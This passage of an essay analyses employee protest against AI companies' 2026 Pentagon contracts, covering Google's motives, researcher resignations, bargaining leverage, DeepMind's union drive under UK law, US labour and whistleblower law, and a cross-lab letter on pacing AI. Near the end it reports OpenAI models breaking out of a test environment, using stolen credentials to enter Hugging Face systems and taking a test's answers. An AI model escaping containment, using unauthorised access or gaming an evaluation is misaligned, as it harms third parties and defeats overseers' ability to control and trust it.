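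Another possibility is that Google was afraid, though fear alone does not explain such weak terms. It had watched the government punish Anthropic, and one of the two designations was still in force when Google signed. Nolan notes that Google could argue that refusing would carry serious legal and business risks. But OpenAI obtained firmer wording on surveillance in March, after the government had announced Anthropic's punishment. If Google was afraid but reluctant, it could at least have asked for the same wording, though perhaps it did and the Pentagon refused.

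There is also direct evidence that some of Google's leaders wanted the work. At a staff meeting in January, before the ultimatum to Anthropic, Hassabis said that the company was "leaning more" into defence and national security contracts and that he was "very comfortable" with its approach. Claw Times took these quotations from a Business Insider report based on a recording. They are independent of Turner's account and consistent with both the removal of the weapons pledge in 2025 and Walker's memo. In a comment below his essay, Turner gave his impression that Hassabis and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had supported the deal and that Dean had opposed it only weakly.

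Google's management was not unanimous. Turner says that one unnamed senior person worked hard to stop the deal, and the managers who reassured him in March may have believed what they said. Hassabis's remarks also don't show what Pichai thought. Still, the best-supported explanation for the deal is that Google's top executives approved of defence work. That would account for much of the inaction Turner describes, since they would have had little reason to fight the contract. The government's threat may then have mattered mainly as another argument for signing. Proof that Google had asked for OpenAI's wording and been refused would make fear the more likely explanation.

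## Resignations and employees' bargaining power

If employees cannot persuade their managers, as happened at Google in April 2026, they can still resign or threaten to. Even executives who like a contract may give it up if they would otherwise lose essential employees.

### What a departure costs a company

When an employee threatens to resign, managers have to weigh the harm the departure would do against the harm of giving in. In 2026, giving in meant losing a Pentagon contract and perhaps receiving the same punishment as Anthropic.

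When an employee resigns, the company first has to pay for a replacement. Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers has driven pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Google once paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer and part of the team at his start-up, Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026. Replacing one such person can cost more than the Pentagon agreement that Anthropic lost, which was worth at most $200 million. It would still cost much less than the several billion dollars Anthropic expected to lose from all the government's measures.

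When employees resign, the lost time may hurt a company more than the money. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* points out that research programmes depend on trust and on people who remember what the team has already tried, so frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle everyone else. These disruptions do the most harm to a company that is behind its competitors. Google was in that position in August, when it had missed three release deadlines for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*).

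Departures can also make recruitment harder. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October, told Biddle that DeepMind had been "a dream company" to join. A company with that reputation can attract people whom money alone would not, but it may lose this advantage if former employees say publicly that the reputation is undeserved. Amodei seems to value such appeal, since he has reportedly worried that new recruits come to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission.

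DeepMind became worse at keeping people. According to figures from the data provider Zeki, published by Fortune (2026), it hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. These numbers do not measure protest. The ratio also falls when a company hires fewer people, and the DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan blamed the departures on aggressive poaching, frustration at falling behind, and the hope of getting rich at companies about to go public. They also described burnout, and one engineer had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time.

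One advantage of threatening to resign, rather than resigning, is that managers can still respond. The people who publicly resigned over the 2026 contracts did so after their companies had signed, when it was too late to bargain over those contracts. Their resignations could still make it harder for the companies to sign another.

### Who left over military contracts

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, resigned in early March, about a week after the company announced its Pentagon deal. She said she was acting on "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). In a passage quoted by Nolan, she wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". In a later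 post, reported in Futurism's *Open Season*, she called the issue "a governance concern first and foremost", saying that OpenAI had rushed the announcement before defining the guardrails. Altman had posted the additional surveillance clauses on 2 March, before she left, so her resignation did not cause that concession.

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June, six weeks after Google signed the contract. He had worked on its AI safety team for more than two years. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he says that he had been thinking about leaving since February, partly because he might do better safety work elsewhere, and that he would probably have stayed a few more months without the contract. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published the essay.

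René Mayrhofer's resignation also became public in June. He had joined Google in 2017 as director of platform security for Android and later became a principal engineer. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* reports that he objected to Google's growing ties with the US military and its retreat from earlier environmental and ethical commitments. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, reports that he called the decision "unavoidable". In July, Turner knew of nobody else who had left over the deal.

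Two DeepMind employees followed in October. Liguori, a research engineer since 2023, resigned in the week of 19 October. She had begun to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public in April, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and said she no longer believed their technology would have "a net positive impact on society". Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had dismissed the contract's restrictions as "meaningless weasel words" in the spring, also left, objecting to Google's lack of oversight.

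Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported in August that multiple employees publicly blamed the April deal for their exit. Others may have left for the same reason without saying so, since job seekers gain little by criticising a former employer. Still, public resignations are few compared with the 600 or more people who asked Pichai to refuse classified work. About a dozen employees resigned over Project Maven in 2018.

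It is unclear whether Jeff Dean also left in protest. In August he left with several colleagues to found a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner welcomed the departure as honouring Dean's 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, but acknowledged that no public information connects it to the Pentagon. Companies do not usually invest in the ventures of employees who resign in protest, although Dean may have had more than one reason for leaving.

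Other researchers resigned in 2026 over the dangers of AI in general. In February, a former head of safeguards research at Anthropic warned as he left that "the world is in peril", and a departing OpenAI researcher said that the technology might manipulate users in ways nobody yet understands, CNN (2026) reported. Both spoke about two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum. Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, announced his departure on 8 September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Two of the three left Anthropic, the one leading developer that had refused the Pentagon's terms, so their resignations shouldn't be counted as protests against military contracts.

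### What weakens the threat

Resigning is easier for people who expect to find another job quickly. Laura Nolan, who left Google over Project Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had reduced tech workers' influence. She added that companies want to spend the money on AI, which they hope may replace engineers. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, so a manager who loses an ordinary programmer may not need another. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that as automation shrinks the workforce, fewer people remain to mount the kind of opposition that ended Google's part in Maven.

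High pay can also make quitting expensive, even for rich employees, because technology companies pay much of it in shares that employees receive gradually, or "vest", over several years. Suppose an engineer gets shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years. Quitting after one year would mean giving up $3 million, or more if the share price rises.

The most sought-after researchers are in a better position because they can leave at little financial cost if they are willing to work for a competitor. Curi reports that their perks include favourable vesting schedules, and Turner notes that people who move from one top laboratory to another usually collect a large bonus. A protester who objects to all the competitors gets no bonus, but some employees have earned enough to live for years without a salary.

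Employees who object to Google's terms also have fewer places to go, because by May five other companies had accepted similar ones. An engineer who left Google over the terms and joined one of those companies would have the same complaint. Google's managers could tell anyone threatening to leave that the rest of the industry had signed too. That argument makes the decision less embarrassing for Google, which may matter as much as the narrower choice of jobs.

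Anthropic was an exception, and it was also the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind. Zeki found that 25 percent of those who left over the previous year went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, even though OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon may have attracted some of them, but so may its coming share sale, its better models and the colleagues who had already moved there.

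### Ten stars or a hundred engineers

A rough calculation supports Turner's view that about ten people who are very hard to replace would matter more to Pichai than a hundred research engineers. If replacing an engineer costs an illustrative $500,000, replacing a hundred costs $50 million. If replacing a leading researcher costs $200 million, replacing ten costs $2 billion, roughly what Google paid for Shazeer and part of his team.

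A small group is vulnerable because the company may need to win back only one or two people to defeat it. Suppose ten researchers agree to resign unless Google drops a contract, and each has an 80% chance of holding firm, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all ten hold firm is 0.8^10, or about 11%. But Google might give in to fewer than ten, so the plan's chance of success depends heavily on how many must hold firm.

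| How many of the ten must hold firm | Probability that enough of them do |
|---|---|
| All ten | 0.11 |
| At least eight | 0.68 |
| At least seven | 0.88 |
| At least five | 0.99 |

If the plan depends on one indispensable person, who has the same 0.8 probability of holding firm, it has a 0.8 chance of working. That is far better than the chance for a plan that needs all ten people to hold firm, and a little worse than for one that needs seven of them. Turner's decision to rely on Dean alone therefore made sense if he thought that nobody else mattered much or that too many members of a group would give in.

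The table's figures also apply only if each researcher decides independently. Turner doubted that they would, because he expected a few retention bonuses to break up a group. Suppose the company approaches the ten researchers one at a time, and each holds firm with probability 0.8 until someone accepts an offer, after which each remaining researcher holds firm with probability 0.3. The chance that at least five hold firm then falls from 0.99 to about 0.55. If the first defection makes everyone else give up, including those who had already refused, the plan works only if nobody defects, and its chance of success is again 0.11, even though five people would have been enough.

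A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google had given some staff large retention bonuses, in cash or shares, to slow the exodus. There is no public evidence that Google used the bonuses to break up a protest, but they would still have that effect because an employee who has just accepted one has more to lose by leaving.

Employees can also encourage one another to hold firm. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal in 2023, each signature made it safer for others to sign, and Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat believable and less risky to carry out. That episode is the best evidence against Turner's view that numbers matter little, although few companies will ever face a staff that united. The best historical evidence for his view is the Group of Nine, the Google engineers who refused to build the air gap in 2018. They had leverage without having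 to resign because a whole line of business was waiting for their work.

Google's own losses in 2026 are harder to interpret. Shazeer, the Nobel laureate John Jumper and Dean all left within two months. Turner had predicted that losing Dean would be a disaster for the company. But Google had already begun training Gemini 4 by then, and by December the model was among the strongest available to the public. Perhaps Dean was less indispensable than Turner believed, or had already done his part of the work. An executive deciding in April could not have known how much losing Dean would matter, and the force of a threat to resign depends on what the executive fears at the time. Pichai tried to keep Dean in August, which suggests that he feared losing him.

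Turner was probably right that a leading researcher has much more leverage than an ordinary engineer. He was less clearly right to treat the two as alternatives, because several colleagues left with Dean, and an executive who expects a team to follow its leader risks losing more than one person. The threat Turner wanted has also never been properly tested, since no researcher of Dean's standing is publicly known to have told Google to choose between them and the Pentagon.

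### Less leverage at Google, more at OpenAI

In 2018 and 2019, protest spread from Google to Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce. Meredith Whittaker, a Google researcher who helped organise a staff walkout, said in Fortune's *Inside Google's civil war* that she saw few other structures "checking tech power", so workers were taking responsibility. By May 2026, Nolan's sources at Google thought workers had lost most of their influence. They said a petition and a few resignations no longer moved management.

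Curi concluded almost the opposite in October, that a small group of elite researchers was challenging executives, shaping company policy and complicating negotiations with Washington. Researchers and other employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, had dropped a planned donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised. An OpenAI investor said chief executives now had to take safety seriously and embrace regulation to keep their best people.

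The two reports largely describe different workers. Nolan's sources discussed mass pressure from staff whom Google could replace, while Curi wrote about people whom companies were paying fortunes to hire. The same advances in AI can weaken the first group's bargaining power and strengthen the second's, at least for a time. According to Axios, even some of the second group expect their expertise to be worth so much only for a limited period, as AI takes over more of the research.

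The demands also differed. A state transparency law applies to OpenAI's competitors as well, so supporting one does not hand them business, whereas refusing a Pentagon contract does. OpenAI's researchers could therefore have enough leverage to win an argument about regulation but not one about military work. The contract OpenAI signed in February suggests they lacked the leverage to win the second argument then. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a settlement with the Pentagon after the clash, but they were pressing executives to keep a position the company had already taken, which is easier than getting executives to abandon one.

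Curi's account may also give researchers too much credit. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies said that executives were adapting to public hostility and a series of safety incidents, and expected some regulation anyway. A source close to the Trump administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, but someone disappointed with the company's politics has a reason to blame its staff. A White House official, by contrast, told Curi that OpenAI had been an excellent partner.

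Being hard to replace did not protect everyone at OpenAI from dismissal. On 1 October the company dismissed three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Curi interpreted the dismissals as a warning about dissent, while OpenAI described the matter as a breach of trust.

### Leaving or staying to influence decisions

Hassabis, who had come to prefer trust to independent boards, wanted to stay so that he could help decide what to do "when a safety issue comes up." Many less powerful employees reason the same way. They think that if everyone with scruples leaves, people without scruples will make the next decision.

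In the shorter of his two accounts, Turner questions whether employees who stay can steer the company. He argues that the Pentagon contract may have been the clearest red line the Gemini project will ever face, and that the people inside did not obtain a single binding restriction. He also thinks staying does harm, because when people who pledged never to support autonomous weapons keep working for a company that has given up control over such uses, others learn that their next pledge means little.

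His evidence is less decisive than it looks, because he concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and outsiders rarely hear about contracts that employees talked their company out of. Google's withdrawal from the drone contest in February is an exception. People with access to the company's ethics reviews may do some good there, even if they could not stop the April deal.

Employees also lose access when they leave. Dean's signature on the brief for Anthropic attracted attention because he was still Google's chief scientist, and Turner could send his framework directly to Hassabis because they worked for the same company. But Turner felt free to tell his story publicly only after he left, and by then Google had signed.

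It can help if some people leave and others stay. When Coxon criticised Anthropic, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns, which made it harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee. Liguori also wrote to her colleagues as well as to management. A resignation like hers does little for employees who stay silent, but it can give those who already agree with her an occasion to say so.

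Some people resign for reasons other than leverage. Turner says he could not do any more work once Google had signed. Liguori no longer wanted to work for a company that was going to help kill people. Like conscientious objectors, who need not expect to stop the war, they can be right to resign even if it changes nothing at the company.

Turner offers people who signed the 2018 pledge three honest choices: explain publicly how staying is consistent with it, admit that they no longer stand by it, or quit. The first is easier than he implies, because the pledge is vague about what counts as support. A commitment to quit would have helped Turner's campaign more if it had named the contract terms that would trigger it, because Pichai would then have known before signing the contract that Google risked losing employees by accepting those terms.

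## Unions, legal protection and employers' responses

A union would let employees object together without resigning. An employer that has recognised a union must negotiate with it, but only about certain subjects. Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to form the first recognised union at a leading AI developer. They want a say over who uses their work, but Parliament did not design union recognition for that purpose.

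### The drive at DeepMind

The campaign began more than a year before Google's Pentagon deal. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. By April, about 300 DeepMind employees in London wanted to unionise and at least five had quit, according to Slashdot's *Google's DeepMind UK Team Reportedly Seeks to Unionize*, relaying a Financial Times report. The Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza drove much of the campaign, according to organisers interviewed in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). One organiser had joined because AI was helping authoritarian governments generally, and counted the US government among them.

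In early May 2026, a week after Google signed the Pentagon contract, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98 percent of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, points out that nobody had asked the rest of the staff. Without a membership figure, it is hard to judge from the 98 percent how popular the union was.

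The CWU and Unite, a large general union, then wrote to management. The employees wanted Google to end American and Israeli military use of its AI, restore the old pledge, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They were also considering "research strikes", in which staff would avoid work likely to improve Gemini significantly, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

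Google had ten working days to answer. On 19 May it declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. This opened a period of 20 working days for negotiation, which the two sides could extend (Muvija M, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). A Google spokesperson called the offer "a standard next step". The Communication Workers Union welcomed it and said in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) that it expected a ballot of staff within months.

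The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that managers had left the talks to the personnel department, which treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), an account of a WIRED report, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent tribunal that can force an employer to recognise a union. On 1 December Steinhorn described the employees' vote as upcoming.

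Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. The CWU said "over 1,000 workers" in May, WIRED reported roughly 1,000 in November, all in product-focused roles, and Steinhorn gave a figure of 1,200 in December. These figures are consistent if the true number is somewhat above 1,000, or if Steinhorn counted everyone in the London office. The CAC will work from a list of names that Google must supply. Either way, the union would cover only part of the workforce, since DeepMind had about 2,000 UK employees in 2025 and Google as a whole has about 7,000.

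### How recognition works in Britain

Most British employers that recognise a union do so voluntarily. A union that fails to persuade the employer can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), which appoints a panel made up of a chair, someone who has represented employers and someone who has represented workers. Under *Statutory Recognition*, the CAC's guide for applications made since 30 October 2026, the employer has five working days to reply and list everyone in the "bargaining unit", the group the union wants to represent. If the CAC received the DeepMind application on the day the unions filed it, Google's reply was due on 19 November.

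The panel first checks that at least 10 percent of the workers in the unit belong to the union and that no other independent union already represents any of them. It then decides whether the unit is appropriate. Lewis Silkin (2026), an employment law firm, says compatibility with effective management is an especially important factor, because a union could otherwise choose a unit made up of a small group of its supporters.

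This could be the riskiest stage for the DeepMind unions. Google might argue that it does not manage one laboratory's product staff separately from everyone else. If the panel agreed and expanded the unit to all 7,000 of Google's UK employees, the unions would need 700 members to continue, instead of about 120. They would also have to win over people in sales and administration. The unions seem to have considered this wider group, since Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* is open to any Google employee in the UK.

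If more than half of the unit are union members, the panel can declare the union recognised without a vote. It may still hold a ballot, for example if there is evidence that many members do not want the union to bargain for them, according to *Ballot on union recognition*, the government's advice to employers. If half or fewer are members, the panel must hold a secret ballot, and the union and the employer share the cost equally.

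The rules became easier for unions on 6 April 2026. The table shows the two main changes, as described in the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). The government can also lower the membership requirement to as little as 2 percent, but had not done so as of August, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

| Test | Before 6 April 2026 | Since then | In a unit of 1,200 |
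|---|---|---|---|
| Union members needed to apply | 10 percent of the unit | 10 percent of the unit | 120 members |
| Evidence that a majority would probably support the union | Required | Not required | None |
| Recognition without a ballot | More than half are members | More than half are members | 601 members |
| Winning a ballot | Majority of votes, and 40 percent of the whole unit | Majority of votes | Formerly at least 480 votes; now 301 if 601 people vote |

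The last change could decide the result at DeepMind. The organisers told Steinhorn they hope that over half of the 1,200 will vote and that most of those will vote yes. If they only just achieved both aims, they would have about 301 yes votes, a quarter of the unit, which is enough now but would have been far too few before April. About as many people wanted to unionise in 2025.

If the unions lose, they cannot apply again for three years, according to the Central Arbitration Committee (2014). By then the contracts they object to could be well established. Unions can lose even after a long campaign. Staff at the video game company Rockstar voted against a union recognition deal in November, days after the company released Grand Theft Auto VI (Kerr, 2026).

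### What the union could bargain over

DeepMind's management argues that a recognised union could negotiate over pay and conditions but not over which contracts the company accepts. The law mostly supports this position. Under the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, compulsory recognition covers "negotiations relating to pay, hours and holidays", and the two sides negotiate over other matters only if both agree to.

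The leading case on those words is the Court of Appeal's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017). Jet2, a low-cost airline, had refused to negotiate with the pilots' union over how it drew up rosters, arguing that the law covered only core terms that would become individual contractual rights. Lord Justice Underhill rejected that argument. He held that a proposal need only relate to pay, hours or holidays in the ordinary sense, so the union could ask for a joint committee to monitor the rosters. But he accepted that some connections would be "too remote or indirect", and the union's own barrister conceded that a rest lounge for pilots did not relate to their hours.

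If a lounge is too remote from hours, a ban on selling Gemini to the Pentagon and an ethics body that examines contracts surely are too. The right to refuse work is a closer question, because it concerns what an individual employee has to do all day. But the same Act has a wider definition of collective bargaining, which includes "allocation of work or the duties of employment", and Parliament expressly excluded that definition from compulsory recognition.

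The unions might secure partial protection by proposing that nobody should lose salary or a bonus for declining a military project. Underhill gave pay based on performance evaluations as an example of something a union can negotiate, and a rule about how managers evaluate a refusal seems similar. The rule would not stop Google from dismissing the person, though, and a tribunal might still find its connection to pay too remote. It is also unclear whether the rule could cover shares, a large part of compensation at technology companies. Jet2 disputed that a share scheme counted as "pay", and the court left the question open.

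Even on a subject that qualifies for collective bargaining, Google would only have to negotiate. Underhill thought Jet2 had confused having to discuss a proposal with having to accept it, and he said it could reject anything it considered harmful to its business. If the two sides cannot agree how to bargain, the CAC imposes a procedure that a court can enforce, but it cannot impose the outcome of the bargaining.

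### Whether a right to refuse could be won

A right to refuse work on ethical grounds would therefore have to come from a voluntary agreement. The minister who introduced the narrow definition in 1999 expected such agreements to be common. He called pay, hours and holidays "a minimalist selection" that both employers and unions would find restrictive, giving them a reason to agree on something broader. That reasoning applies poorly to Google, which benefits from a definition that excludes its military contracts from bargaining.

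Even if Google agreed, the union might not be able to enforce the agreement. Lewis Silkin notes that most collective agreements in Britain are binding "in honour only", so neither side can sue the other for breaking them. However, some terms can become part of each employee's own contract, which the employee can then enforce. An individual right to refuse certain projects could plausibly become such a term, but a promise to set up an ethics body probably could not. A contractual right would protect the employees it covered much better than the 2018 AI Principles, because Google could not change it just by editing its website.

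A right to refuse work would protect the employee's conscience but might not stop the work, since Google could assign other engineers unless those who refused were as hard to replace as the Group of Nine.

Employees could also strike for the right to refuse military projects. British law protects a strike only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as working conditions or the allocation of work, and only after a postal ballot and notice to the employer. A strike demanding that Google cancel the Pentagon contract could fail the employment test. A strike for the right to refuse would have a better chance of passing, though winning that right would change Google's business less. Informal "research strikes" without a ballot would be riskier still. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union effort before she resigned in October, told Steinhorn that the makers of Gemini "cannot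 afford strikes", but added that a strike was not close.

The organisers may do better through publicity than through the statute. They told Steinhorn that managers had become "timid" about opposing the union since Liguori's resignation. One researcher told Nolan in May that the leverage of Google's staff had never been very direct, and had always come from making controversial projects too damaging to continue. The researcher hoped a union might get a place in the company's ethics reviews or even on Alphabet's board, though British law would not entitle it to either.

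### Google's reply and the staff who object

Google says it respects employees' right to make an informed choice and has listened "to both those seeking to unionize and those opposed". It has not said how many are opposed or why. Some may object because a recognised union bargains for everyone in the unit, including those who never joined. An engineer who supports Google's defence work may not want representatives who campaign against it, and one who dislikes that work may still prefer to negotiate their own pay.

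According to the organisers, management also told staff early on that unions were undemocratic. Steinhorn reports that this argument "fell flat". It has some merit under the new rules, since 301 people could decide for 1,200. But most other elections also bind people who don't vote, and anyone in the unit who opposes the union can vote against it.

Critics can point to DeepMind's own contracts as a more obvious restriction on employees' freedom. When Liguori resigned, she disclosed that her contract forbade her from ever disparaging the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported on 5 November that staff were challenging the clause and that Google would ease the terms for new employees. By December, according to Steinhorn, the company was considering changing existing contracts too. OpenAI had backed down over a similar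 clause in 2024.

The Employment Rights Act 1996 prevents British employers from using such a clause against the whistleblowers it protects. The Act covers reports of crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety, among other things. An employee who objects to a lawful contract on moral grounds is not reporting any of these, so a lifetime ban could still silence criticism like Liguori's.

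### Protest under US labour law

Most leading AI developers are American, and employees in the United States have some legal protection even without a union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids employers to punish employees for acting together for their "mutual aid or protection", which lawyers call protected concerted activity. This clearly covers employees who jointly ask for higher pay, but it may not cover those who jointly ask Google not to supply the Pentagon with weapons technology.

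In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the law protected employees at a paper company who wanted to distribute a newsletter criticising, among other things, the president's veto of a higher minimum wage. The court reasoned that workers may try to improve their position through politics as well as through their own employer. But it added that some causes are too loosely connected to people's interests as employees to be protected.

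Two nurses at a New York nursing home called a state hotline because the building was dangerously hot. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held in *Waters of Orchard Park* that the Act did not protect the call, because the nurses were worried about the residents and not about their own working conditions. Engineers who object to the surveillance of strangers are in much the same position.

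Employees are more likely to be legally protected if they ask for something that affects their own jobs, such as a transfer away from military projects or a promise not to punish those who refuse such work. The 2026 letters mostly made other demands. "We Will Not Be Divided" asked for limits on how the Pentagon uses AI and did not mention the signatories' own work. This made the letter's moral appeal simpler but weakened the signatories' legal protection.

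The form of a protest also affects whether the law protects it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that strikers who occupy a factory lose their protection, which could also count against employees who stage a sit-in. In 1953 it upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their dispute over working conditions. An employer might make a similar argument for dismissing a researcher who publicly calls Gemini unfit for military use.

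The Act does not protect supervisors, managers who help to make company policy, or independent contractors. A supervisor is anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other staff, so the exclusion probably covers many senior researchers who run teams. It would also cover most of the directors and vice presidents who signed the April letter to Sundar Pichai. This often makes senior staff, whose signatures worry management most, easier to dismiss than their junior colleagues.

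Employees on work visas have the same rights under the Act but much more to lose. A foreign engineer on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A complaint to the board can take years, and a worker who wins normally gets reinstatement and lost pay but no punitive damages. Some visa holders may also fear the government, which in 2025 revoked the visas of foreign students over pro-Palestinian activism. The president appoints the labour board's members and its chief prosecutor, so employees who oppose the administration's demands depend on the administration's appointees for protection against their employer.

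The Alphabet Workers Union has organised Google staff since 2021 without being their recognised bargaining agent, so it can campaign on military contracts but cannot make Google negotiate about them. Recognition would not solve this problem, because American employers' duty to bargain covers wages, hours and working conditions, and courts have generally left decisions about the direction of the business to management.

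### What whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report.

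The protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on Gemini's speed would not qualify. The danger must involve a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, which includes help with a biological weapon and a model escaping its developer's control, but not mass surveillance.

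SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". It would probably not protect an employee who reported that the Pentagon was using a model for something dangerous but lawful. The lawmakers were mainly concerned with accidents and criminals, and the exclusion keeps the law from covering much of what the 2026 protesters feared.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a manager, and a federal statute protects employees of defence contractors who report lawbreaking or a specific danger to the public related to a contract. Neither law helps an employee who complains that the law permits too much, and none of these laws entitles anyone to give classified information to a newspaper. Engineers may also have nothing to report about a model in classified use.

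### Dismissals and closed forums

Google has treated people who occupied its offices far more harshly than people who signed letters. After the sit-ins over Project Nimbus in April 2024, it first dismissed 28 employees, according to The Next Web, and further dismissals brought the total to about 50. Google said everyone it dismissed had helped disrupt the workplace, but the protesters said some had not. The dismissed workers complained to the labour board that Google had punished them for protected activity. Such a complaint starts an investigation and does not establish that Google broke the law. The ruling on factory occupations would give Google a strong defence against those who refused to leave, but not against anyone who had only stood by.

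In December 2020 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board accused Google of illegally dismissing two employees a year before. One had written a browser message that reminded colleagues of their right to organise, and the other had protested against Google's hiring of a consultancy known for resisting unions. Both had acted over employees' own rights at work, so the accusation did little to help people who object to what the company sells.

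The Next Web's conclusion that Google removes employees who object publicly is too sweeping. Google did not, for example, dismiss Alex Turner over his months of campaigning against the Pentagon's terms. The dismissals may still have frightened people who had never considered a sit-in, which would help to explain why so many signatories of the open letter hid their names.

Microsoft has also dismissed employees who protested. In October 2024 it fired two who had organised a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Two engineers lost their jobs in April 2025 after they interrupted the company's fiftieth anniversary celebrations to denounce its sales to the Israeli military, and four more people lost theirs that August after protests that included a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. In September, Microsoft cut off some of the services it supplied to an Israeli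 military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. This met part of the protesters' demands, but Smith credited the newspaper's reporting, so the decision cannot be attributed to the protests alone.

Companies have also made it harder for employees to find one another. In August 2019 Google told staff to avoid disruptive arguments about politics at work, and that November it replaced its weekly company-wide meeting with a monthly one about products and business. It also closed mailing lists and its internal social network, which removed other places to organise. In May 2025 Microsoft began blocking internal emails containing words such as "Palestine" and "Gaza", saying it wanted to reduce mass political messages to people who had not asked for them.

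Managers have a reasonable case for some limits on political email, since few people want thousands of such messages at work. American law mostly allows these limits. In 2019 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that employers may generally reserve their email systems for business, provided they do not discriminate against messages about unions. But the limits make petitions harder to organise, as Turner found.

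British unions have had a right to seek access to workplaces since 30 October 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that three days later Google agreed to let Prospect, a union that is not part of the DeepMind application, recruit at its UK offices, including the one at King's Cross in London. The agreement lets union officials talk to Google's employees about the benefits of joining, according to *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026). It does not oblige Google to bargain with Prospect.

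## Employees asking the government to restrain AI development

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government for the means to slow AI development if it ever becomes too dangerous. Some of the signatories had also opposed the Pentagon's terms and wanted their companies to stand up to the government.

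### What the signatories asked for

They feared that AI would soon do most AI research, so that each generation of models could build the next faster than people could understand or control it. On 4 June, Anthropic had become the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and took the answers to a cybersecurity test they were being tested on.

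The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request was for the US government to "support an international effort" to create the technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

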